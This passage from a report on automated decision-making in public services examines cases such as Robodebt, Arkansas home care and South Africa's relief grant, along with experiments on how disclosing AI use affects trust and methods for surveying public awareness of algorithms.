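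To address both kinds of ignorance, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments say on their websites that they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and give people a clear route to review. It also recommended that officials identify important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Publication would have mattered more in this case. Kyrou expects that under the new rules the tribunal would have taken steps to deal with the scheme by March 2017. He was speaking about reforms to his own institution, but he is right that a department would find it much harder to ignore a published ruling than a private one.

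### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of help. The state then gave this task to an algorithm, which sorted people into categories by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each category a set number of hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved.

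They noticed immediately because the aide came less often, and some asked why. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who represented them, has described clients whose nurses told them that the computer had set the hours. These clients gained personal awareness from a remark, like the men who heard in passing that "the computer" had identified them to police. The clients still did not know which of their answers had mattered, and neither did the nurses.

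De Liban needed a lawsuit to get the testimony and documents that revealed errors in the software, including mistakes in how it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. No client could have found these errors by comparing her needs with her hours. She could have told a hearing officer that she needed more help, but an officer who accepted the category as correct would have had no reason to give her more hours.

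The recipients won on a different point. State law requires agencies to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. In Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, agreeing that the recipients were likely to show that the department had not properly announced the change. In 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm until the department adopted it through the correct procedure. Announcing a rule to the public is separate from explaining it adequately to each recipient, so an agency could satisfy the Ledgerwood ruling with an announcement that few home-care recipients would ever read.

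The Arkansas case supports the campaigners' argument better than Robodebt does. The clients could see that they had lost hours of care and knew whom to blame, but they could not show that the new hours were wrong until someone had examined the software. Knowing that a computer had set everyone's hours also let the lawyers challenge a single rule. Otherwise they might have argued dozens of separate cases about how long it takes to help a person dress.

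### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no other support. It now pays R370 a month to about eight million people. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the government automatically checked applicants' incomes against their bank accounts and official databases. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the automated result as final. Appeals were also online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new digital process. The regulations changed several things at once, so the automated checks may not account for the whole fall.

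The bank check treated a deposit as income, even if the money was a temporary loan or the applicant had received it on someone else's behalf. According to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), the system excluded anyone who seemed to have more than R624. An applicant who had borrowed R700 from her sister would have failed the check, and she could not have guessed that the loan was the problem unless she knew about the check.

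Even then, her appeal might have failed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people in 33 per cent of cases and that officials rejected 99 per cent of appeals. If both figures are right, and people who appealed were no less likely to qualify than other rejected applicants, a sound appeal process would have accepted about a third of appeals. The figures come from one side of the case, but even a much lower error rate would be hard to reconcile with officials rejecting 99 per cent of appeals.

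The two organisations started their case in July 2023. They argued that the regulations and the application procedure unfairly denied the grant to millions of people entitled to it, and did not ask the court to correct any single applicant's result. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria agreed and declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*). The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living.

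The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, when the social development department told Parliament that the wait was delaying its plan for a permanent income support policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The court could still overturn the High Court's findings.

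Gaffley works at the Global Center on AI Governance, which has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside body that advises the judges. His account is therefore partisan, though the dates and the High Court's orders are on the public record. Applicants could hardly miss that they were dealing with a computer, since they had to apply through one. They lacked a working way to appeal, and telling them more about the algorithm would not have provided it.

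### One case and many cases

For a person with a single appeal, knowing about the software is sometimes essential but often only helpful. She most needs to know about it when the agency relies on a fact she would not think to dispute, such as a loan from her sister, or when the category the software gave her decides the outcome. If a tribunal will look at her circumstances afresh, she needs this knowledge least.

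Knowing about one's own case hardly helps to show whether a system treats a whole group badly. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 2 per cent of payments to citizens and 4 per cent of payments to foreign nationals. A foreign national who wins her appeal gets her money back but learns nothing about this difference. Someone who collected 500 cases from each group would expect to find about 10 wrongful stops among the citizens and 20 among the foreign nationals, a gap that could still be due to chance. With 1,000 cases from each group, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claimants can't collect that many cases by comparing letters with their neighbours.

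The people who need to know about the system for this purpose are those who can see many cases or ask for the records. The Public Law Project had to know that DWP's Advances model existed to obtain the department's own analysis of disparities in it, but no claimant had to know that the model had scored her. In Miami, the chief public defender could not look for a pattern among his clients until reporters showed him which of them police had identified by facial recognition.

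Wide awareness among affected people can still help, because it brings cases together. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* notes in a footnote that class actions are often just collections of individual disputes, which lawyers combine for convenience. A lawyer can combine them only after noticing what they have in common, which De Liban learned when his clients repeated what the nurses had told them. Somebody must then be able to act on the pattern. In Australia, the department kept using the same method even though its lawyers had reviewed repeated rulings against it.

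### Francisco Arteaga's right to information

Arteaga knew far more than most defendants about the system used on him, and he also had a court ruling in his favour. After a robbery at a shop in New Jersey, New York police ran a face search that returned him as a possible match. Witnesses then picked his photograph from a set that police showed them. This looked like an ordinary eyewitness identification, but because his lawyers knew about the search, they could argue that the witnesses had seen his picture only because the search had returned him.

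They needed details of the search to make that argument well, but the police were withholding them. Those details might have shown, for instance, that another possible match looked more like the robber. The police still withheld them after an appeals court ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to such information, and he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge after four years in jail.

Arteaga had completed every step in the campaigners' argument. He knew he had been harmed, traced the harm to the software, and won a right to documents. But the documents never came, and a plea offered a way to end the case without waiting for them. Knowing about the search helped Quran Reid more, because his lawyer needed only to compare two faces, and the case collapsed without any technical evidence. How much a defendant gains from learning about a face search depends heavily on how quickly he can use that knowledge,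 especially if he is in jail. The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in the Miles case has since strengthened defendants' rights, but a right to disclosure still does little to help a prisoner if the state is slow to comply.

### Whether people would take legal action

Knowing that a computer made a decision might also discourage people from challenging it, if they think that nobody is responsible or that software is too hard to argue with. RAND, an American research organisation, tested this in a survey experiment that gave 5,000 American adults two stories (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*). In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefit as potentially fraudulent and refused it. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned respondents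 to a version in which either an AI algorithm or people had made the assessment.

The researchers then asked respondents how likely they would be to take various steps if this happened to them. For respondents who thought the process unfair, the table shows the share who said they were somewhat or very likely to take each step.

| Story and who decided | Take no action | Complain or appeal | File a lawsuit | Join a class action |
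|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, algorithm | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Job, people | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefit, algorithm | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefit, people | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

The algorithm did not discourage people from challenging the decision. For the job, the only statistically significant difference was that people were more willing to join a class action against the algorithm's decision. For the benefit, they were also more willing to appeal and less likely to do nothing. Treyger and colleagues conclude that worries about algorithms discouraging legal action may be overstated, at least in this setting.

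The table probably understates the effect because it leaves out people who thought the process fair. In the benefit story, 70 per cent of those who read about an algorithm thought the process unfair, against 41.5 per cent of those who read about officials. Of everyone who read each version, at least 61 per cent would be likely to appeal against the algorithm's decision and at least 33 per cent against the officials'. The true difference may be smaller than the gap between these minimums, since some people who thought the process fair would presumably still appeal against a wrong refusal.

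It is much easier to say one would appeal than to do it. Of the Dutch respondents who reported a real decision that an organisation could not explain, 39 per cent had complained to nobody, whereas 23.8 per cent of RAND's respondents expected to do nothing if an algorithm unfairly refused a benefit claim. The comparison is rough, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. RAND's respondents were also told that the claimant was eligible, whereas many real claimants don't appeal because they doubt that they are. The algorithm in RAND's story decided the claim alone, while Joan's only sent her claim to an official.

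Every respondent in the experiment learned who or what had made the decision, so the results cannot show how many more people would challenge a decision if they were told that an algorithm was involved. To find that out, researchers would need a third version of the benefit story, in which the claimant gets a letter like Joan's that refuses the money without mentioning how the agency chose her claim.

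## Whether knowing about the algorithm raises or lowers trust

In a growing number of experiments, participants trusted a doctor or a firm less after hearing that the doctor or firm used AI. Public bodies often hope that being open about their software will make people trust them more. If it lowers trust instead, an official at Joan's agency who wants to protect its reputation has a reason not to mention in her letter that software scored her claim.

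### Trust and trustworthiness

Joan's trust in the agency may not match its trustworthiness, which depends on things like how often the software flags honest claimants and how reliably staff correct its mistakes. Surveys can measure her trust, but only an audit can show how well the agency and its software work.

Patients face the same difficulty with doctors. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) write in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients usually can't judge a doctor's performance, so their trust is related to how empathetic and communicative the doctor seems rather than directly to competence. They add that distrust of medical AI may be warranted, because some systems are biased or perform poorly. A fall in trust after disclosure is therefore not always a bad outcome. A claimant who trusted DWP less after reading the department's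 own analysis of nationality disparities in its Advances model would not obviously be making a mistake.

High trust among people who do not know about a system is weak evidence that they approve of it. Suppose 20 of 100 claimants know that software scores claims. If 8 of those 20 trust the agency, and 62 of the other 80 do, a survey would find that 70 per cent of claimants trust it, though only 40 per cent of those who know about the software do. This alone doesn't show that knowledge lowers trust, because some of the 20 may have learned about the software through a bad experience. Researchers avoid this problem by running experiments in which they choose at random what each participant is told.

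Openness can also improve decisions without changing anyone's attitude, for example when an auditor finds a fault that no claimant hears about. *Artificial intelligence transparency and public decision making* points out that the debate on opening up AI has focused much more on the quality of decisions than on whether the public accepts them.

### Experiments on government

The clearest evidence that the effect depends on the message comes from a British experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), led from LMU Munich. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. They recruited 1,201 people through the online panel Prolific, with a mix of sex, age and political affiliation similar to that of the UK population. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on tax,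 welfare benefits and bail.

For each description, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. In the first, officials did the work. In the second, AI did routine parts of it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three repeated those benefits, and each added a paragraph about one risk: that government would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

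Reading about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or about a third of a standard deviation, compared with reading about officials. It also made people feel less in control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Each of the three paragraphs about risks lowered trust below 3.21 and raised the average sense of having lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

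One added paragraph therefore turned a gain in trust into a loss. The gain may be partly due to overlap between the message and the trust questions, since participants had just read that AI would make government more efficient, and one of the two questions asked whether government could be trusted to "make quick and good decisions". No version told participants only that the government used AI, so the experiment shows how arguments for and against AI affect trust, not how awareness of a system alone affects it.

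A Finnish experiment had a more encouraging result for openness. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports how 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens judged automated decision-making in child protection. Being transparent about the algorithm and leaving discretion to a human both raised the method's perceived legitimacy, meaning how rightful people considered it. Both effects were larger among the administrators, although *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier account of the project, had predicted that citizens would value disclosure more than civil servants would. A ministry that tested a transparency policy on its own managers would probably overestimate its effect on the public.

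Evidence from policing also suggests that explanations raise trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two representative survey experiments using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to make recommendations to members of the public. People trusted the system more when it explained its recommendations. General information about ethical AI seems to have much less effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a Belgian online experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which such information had little effect on trust or on support for government projects. Participants' existing privacy concerns and trust in government predicted their answers better.

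### Experiments on healthcare

In medical experiments, disclosure usually lowers people's opinion of the doctor or the message, though not by much. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina in late 2023. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. They read invented messages from a patient about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, each with a reply written by doctors or by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers randomly labelled the reply as the work of a human or of AI, or gave no label, regardless of who had written it.

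Patients preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Regardless of who wrote the reply, an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Satisfaction was still high, at 78 per cent with the AI label and 81 per cent with none. On average, patients would be about 0.17 points more satisfied with a correctly labelled AI reply than with a correctly labelled doctor's reply.

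Unlabelled replies scored about the same as those with a human label, perhaps because patients assume a person wrote to them unless told otherwise. If so, their satisfaction with unlabelled replies depended partly on believing that a doctor had written them. The study measured satisfaction rather than trust, and software that drafts letters is not an algorithmic system as this report uses the term, so the result is only a rough guide to how patients would react to hearing about a risk score.

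Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, measured trust more directly. They showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. Some versions did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, the doctor's trustworthiness averaged 3.88 without any mention of AI, 3.66 with AI for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. These drops are between 0.26 and 0.32 standard deviations, which the researchers call relatively small. A sentence in a hospital letter might lower trust less, because a doctor who mentions AI in an advertisement may seem to be boasting.

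Trust also depends on what the AI does for the doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people who imagined being patients at four eye appointments. In the first, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in an image of the eye, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

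In the second experiment, the gap in trust appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor first made an independent judgement. Claimants might be similarly reassured to learn that DWP hides its model's score from the employees who review requests.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from what the comparison group believed. In the Dutch police experiments, everybody was dealing with an algorithm, and people who got an explanation trusted it more. The Finnish scenario also concerned an automated assessment. In the Duke experiment and the one with advertisements, people who read nothing about AI probably pictured a human doing the work, so the comparison was between a person and a machine. If so, first telling a claimant that software scored her claim is likely to lower her trust in the agency, and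 a good explanation may restore some of it. None of these experiments gave people the notice first and the explanation later, so they don't show how much trust the explanation would restore.

What people are told about an algorithm also affects their trust in it. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed, all of which involved AI. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed better than a specialist than if it performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. Ratings of trust followed a similar pattern. Training data representative of the US population also helped, but telling people that the data was disproportionately white, male and wealthy did no worse than telling them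 nothing about it. Respondents may have taken silence about the data as a bad sign, or may not have seen why bias in it mattered.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which a detailed account of AI's part in writing an article lowered trust but a one-line disclosure did not. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure.

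People also judge the same kind of automation differently depending on the task. In the Swedish survey of late 2024, Sundberg and colleagues asked whether decisions would be more legally secure if computers rather than civil servants made them. For tax declarations 72 per cent agreed at least to some extent, but only 46 per cent did for income support and 36 per cent for citizenship. Telling Swedes that a computer made a decision might therefore lower their trust in the authorities considerably if the decision was about citizenship, but not if it was about tax.

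Individuals also differ in how much they want to know. One patient interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told, so he would know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The average effect could be close to zero if knowing raised trust in one such group and lowered it in another.

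### Claimants and everyone else

Most of these experiments asked members of the public about a service they were not using at the time. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) compared people who claim benefits with people who don't, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, published in Nature Communications. They ran three studies with 3,249 people in total. In the first two, participants rated their preference for who should handle a claim on a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (an AI program), when the program was faster but wrongly rejected more people.

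| Study | Participants | What they judged | How claimants differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987, of whom 20% claimants | AI 1 to 6 weeks faster, with 5 to 30% more false rejections | 5.9 points less favourable to AI |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462, of whom 48% on Universal Credit | AI 0 to 3 weeks faster, with 0 to 20% more false rejections | 5.7 points less favourable to AI |
| US, December 2024 | 800, of whom 50% claimants | Pairs of AI programs differing in speed and errors | Gave speed about half as much weight |

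On average, participants in the first study would accept a 2.4 percentage point increase in false rejections to get a decision one week earlier, and those in the second would accept 5 points. Claimants were more averse to AI than non-claimants across the range of trade-offs. In Britain, people slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate. Telling some of the British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference to their preferences.

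About half the participants in each study answered for themselves, and the rest answered as a member of the opposite group would. In Britain the researchers paid those guessing 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's true average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

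The contrast is less clear in the American studies, where claimants also made mistakes. In the first study, claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.8 points, while non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance by 6.4. In the third, claimants judged fairly well how much non-claimants cared about speed but underestimated how much they cared about accuracy. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three studies, so that finding is much better supported than the claim that claimants understand non-claimants.

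A gap of about six points is also modest on a 100-point scale. In the British study, when AI and public servants performed equally well, individual answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so many claimants must have been keener on AI than the typical non-claimant. Claimants and non-claimants therefore do not divide into opponents and supporters of welfare AI.

Even a modest gap between claimants and non-claimants affects poll results. When claimants are a fifth of the sample and the gap is 5.9 points, the overall average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A single national figure therefore mostly reflects the views of non-claimants. Reporting claimants separately would not solve this in a poll of 1,000 people that happened to include 100 of them. The margin of error for a percentage among 100 people is about ten points, so pollsters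 would have to recruit extra claimants. The finding that 59 per cent of the British public were concerned about welfare AI may understate concern among people on benefits, and asking other people to imagine being claimants would not correct the figure.

The British study also asked whether people's trust in the government would rise or fall if the government replaced some public servants with the AI program they had just judged. People who disliked a program tended to say their trust would fall, with correlations of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. These correlations are probably inflated, because people answered both questions about the same program in a row. False rejections correlated more strongly with lost trust than speed did with gained trust. When people learned how often a program made mistakes, their trust at least moved in the direction that its error rate justified.

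### People who find out after being harmed

Participants in all these experiments learned about AI from a short text about an imaginary case and had nothing at stake. Quran Reid learned about a facial recognition search from his lawyer after days in jail, and some Dutch parents learned about the risk model years after their payments stopped. People in these situations may be angry about the harm, the software or the concealment, and an experiment that changes a sentence in a story cannot separate these causes.

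The closest experimental evidence comes from workplaces. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who did not, and trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had checked the work, did not remove the effect.

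These results concern generative AI, which can look like a shortcut when a professor or designer uses it. People may judge a benefits agency's fraud score differently. The experiments still allow a rough comparison between disclosure and silence. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by *d*, and exposure by someone else lowers it by a larger amount, *e*. If the chance of exposure is *p*, silence lowers trust more on average when *p* × *e* is greater than *d*. For example, if exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure, silence is worse only when the chance of exposure is above one half.

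The chance of exposure may be far lower in an individual case than for the organisation as a whole. Miami's police told few of the people they arrested after a face search that the search had taken place, and most of the rest might never have found out. A force that cared only about its reputation with each suspect could reasonably have kept quiet. But the force as a whole was much more likely to be exposed, because one newspaper investigation could reveal every case at once. The Dutch tax authority also lost secrecy over its whole model at once, rather than one parent at a time.

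Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how full or partial transparency affects trust, and that people also form opinions from media stories about people harmed by algorithms. To study people like the Dutch parents, researchers would have to follow real claimants before and after the discovery, since it would be unethical to stop a family's benefits to see how it reacted.

### Disclosing when it costs trust

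When disclosure lowers trust, agencies need a reason other than self-interest to tell people about an algorithm. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where it comes from, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. This argument is stronger for a benefits agency or a police force, because a patient who dislikes a doctor's methods can often find another doctor, but someone claiming benefits cannot take the claim to a different agency.

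Disclosure can also change what people do. In Prajod's experiment, readers checked an article's sources more often after even a one-line disclosure, though it did not measurably lower their trust. Similarly, a claimant who knows that software compares her claim with other records has a reason to check that those records are right, though she might not if she trusts the agency completely.

One objection to disclosure is that it may be useless. Cavalier and colleagues discuss the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's view that a bare statement about AI will mean little to patients, while a full explanation of its risks and benefits could overwhelm them. This objection has some force for a hospital's scheduling software, but much less for a system that can stop someone's income, where even a bare statement tells people that AI is used in their own case and gives them something specific to ask about.

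Administrators have a more serious worry that telling people about fraud software will deter them from claiming money they are entitled to. Dong and colleagues warn that a badly balanced system could make people less likely to apply because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. They think the risk is greater when the software has a forbidding name such as "FraudCaster", or when the media call it a "suspicion machine". If 100,000 eligible people read a notice about the software and 0.5 per cent decided not to claim because of it, 500 people would go without support.

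The medical experiments give mixed evidence on whether people would avoid a service because it uses AI. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 to between 3.15 and 3.32 when the advertisement mentioned AI. But the German participants were about as willing to follow a doctor's advice whichever kind of AI support the doctor had used. Fewer people might give up a benefit than choose another doctor, because they would lose far more by doing so.

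None of these experiments counted real claims, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown. If the software does accuse honest people, secrecy would be a poor way to avoid deterring claims, because those people would still be accused and would have had no warning to keep their documents. It would be better to reduce false accusations. An agency could then publish how rarely they happen, which Dong and colleagues' results suggest would increase trust more than promising faster payments.

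## What survey questions can and cannot measure

Joan's agency could survey claimants to find out how many know about its fraud software. Most of what researchers know about public awareness of algorithms comes from surveys, but the results vary greatly with the type of question. The agency could ask claimants to rate their own knowledge, ask what they have heard of, or test them. Each method has its own errors, and with any of them the agency would learn only what a claimant believes about her own case.

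### Self-ratings

The quickest method is to ask people to rate their own knowledge. A claimant might rate the statement "I know how the agency uses software to check claims" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Large studies still use such questions. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) used five self-ratings to measure AI literacy among 3,915 members of a randomly recruited Dutch panel.

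Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test with right and wrong answers. The correlation between ratings and scores, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The combined estimate is 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. A correlation of 0.055 means that self-ratings account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores.

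The estimate is less certain than the number of participants suggests. All three studies come from one research programme, tested German speakers and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest has 77 per cent of the weight, and its published figures are inconsistent. Its article reports a p-value of 0.11 for the correlation, but a correlation of that size among 2,131 people would have a p-value of about 0.02. A p-value of 0.11 would fit a sample of roughly 1,000, so the correlation may have been calculated from only some of the participants.

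A separate team, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), found slightly closer but still weak agreement in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan self-ratings and a test on the same subjects, and the 12 correlations between parts of the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Short questionnaires are never perfectly reliable, which lowers correlations, but adjusting the highest one for this would raise it only to between 0.30 and 0.35.

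The teachers misjudged themselves in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. An agency therefore couldn't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score. When Zhang and colleagues separately analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training, they found overestimation only among those with training. A leaflet about fraud software might likewise make claimants more confident without teaching them much, and it would look like a success in a survey of self-ratings.

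These studies tested knowledge of AI in general, and "Have you heard of this?" is easier to answer accurately than "How well do you understand it?" But people can overstate what they have heard of. *Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research* lists overconfidence and the wish to make a good impression among the problems with self-reported awareness. Self-ratings are the right tool when the agency wants to know how people feel, such as whether claimants feel well informed. The index of rights awareness that Kaun and colleagues used is best read as a measure of confidence.

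### Questions with and without a list

In the Allegheny survey, 8 per cent of people knew of a local algorithm before they saw a list, and only 34 per cent recognised nothing once they had seen one. A list helps people report what they know, because recognising something is easier than recalling it and because the list shows what the researchers mean, even to people who are new to the word "algorithm". But some people will tick whatever sounds likely. True awareness therefore usually lies between the two figures, so it is worth asking both ways.

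The unprompted question has to come first, and online respondents must not be able to go back and change their answers. Surveying the same people again a year later creates a similar problem, because someone who first reads about automated decisions in one questionnaire may truthfully report having heard of them in the next. The Dutch healthcare study faces this risk because researchers will question its panel six times over three years. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute avoided it by drawing a new sample for their second survey.

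Respondents can now use chatbots to answer open questions, which are meant to be answered in their own words. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports that two surveys received false answers that imitated personal experience, with repetitive storylines and uniform phrasing. A chatbot could probably name more of the algorithms a benefits office uses than most claimants could, so a few such answers would make the public look better informed. Asking the open question by telephone would reduce the risk.

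### Invented items

Researchers can detect guessing by asking about something that does not exist. *Understanding and Controlling Response Bias in Needs Assessment Studies* describes a survey that asked people which public agencies they knew of and included some fictitious ones. People who claimed to know the fictitious agencies also claimed to know more of the real ones than other respondents, so surveys of this kind probably overstate awareness. Older people and African Americans were more likely to claim knowledge of the fictitious agencies, so overclaiming can distort comparisons between groups as well as averages. Overclaiming might explain part of the Allegheny finding that non-White residents were more likely than White residents to know of an algorithm.

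The Allegheny list included an opioid risk tool that the county had not yet put into use. The tool was almost an invented item, but people could have heard about it while the county was developing it, so a yes did not prove that they were guessing.

How many people claim to know an invented item depends on how it sounds. In a survey about the effective altruism movement, over 12 per cent of people claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term invented for the survey from familiar words. In the Dutch survey, 37 per cent claimed to know of the invented right, probably because it closely resembles a real one. In a claimant survey, an invented system should sound as plausible as the real ones without closely resembling any of them. Analysts can then use the share of people who claim to know it to correct the other figures.

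Respondents also need an easy way to say that they don't know. In a Pew Research Center (2019) quiz on digital topics, "not sure" was far more common than a wrong answer on many questions. Asked to pick from a list the two companies that Facebook owned, 49 per cent said they were unsure. Without that option, many of them would presumably have guessed, some correctly. "Don't know" answers are also better kept separate from blanks. The paper questionnaire for a 2025–26 public survey by DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, lets people who do not know an answer either cross a "Don't know" box or leave the question empty. In an awareness survey, a blank could then mean either that the person didn't know or that they skipped the question for another reason.

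### Scales built for online media

A scale combines the answers to several questions into one score, which evens out the quirks of any single question. Researchers have built two main kinds of scale to measure awareness of algorithms, one from self-ratings and one from questions with right answers.

*Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021) introduced the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA. People rate how aware they are of statements about a media platform in four areas:

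- content filtering, meaning that algorithms choose what a user sees
- automated decision-making, meaning that software makes those choices
- human–algorithm interplay, meaning that users' behaviour and the algorithm's choices affect each other
- ethical considerations, such as bias and privacy

Each area has three or four statements. To validate the scale for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, its developers used factor analysis, which tests whether answers within an area rise and fall together more closely than answers from different areas. In *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness Scale*, Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024) found that Turkish undergraduates also answered consistently, with a reliability of 0.74 to 0.81 for the separate areas and 0.90 overall. But people can be consistently wrong, and these statistics don't show whether the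 students' answers were correct.

Another team developed an algorithm literacy scale in Germany in 2019, using multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It started with 46 questions, 20 on where algorithms are used and 26 on how they work. The researchers cut these to 32 after testing them on 331 internet users, then to 22 after a second survey of 1,041 people, leaving 11 on each subject. Some questions named things that do not use algorithms, such as printed magazines, to see whether people would rule them out. The researchers dropped a question on whether algorithms use our dreams as data because 97 per cent of people got it right, so it did little to distinguish between respondents.

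They chose the final questions with a Rasch model, which assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

where *p* is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, *θ* is the person's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. If answers fit this pattern, a simple count of right answers is enough to rank people. The model also allows researchers to add new questions later and still compare scores.

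The German team then checked the scores against other measures. People with more education scored higher, and high scorers were better at practical tasks such as predicting which video YouTube would play next. In one task, however, high scorers were slightly more likely than low scorers to say that a television remote control had something to do with algorithms, which the researchers had marked as wrong. These respondents may have been thinking of smart televisions, which recommend programmes.

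### Why these scales do not transfer

Neither scale would work in a benefits office without major changes, starting with the subject of the questions. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrcin et al., 2024), a literature review, covers social media, online shops, dating apps and video streaming. In the British survey, far more people had heard of large language models than of AI that assesses welfare eligibility, so knowledge of online systems is a poor guide to knowledge of those in public services.

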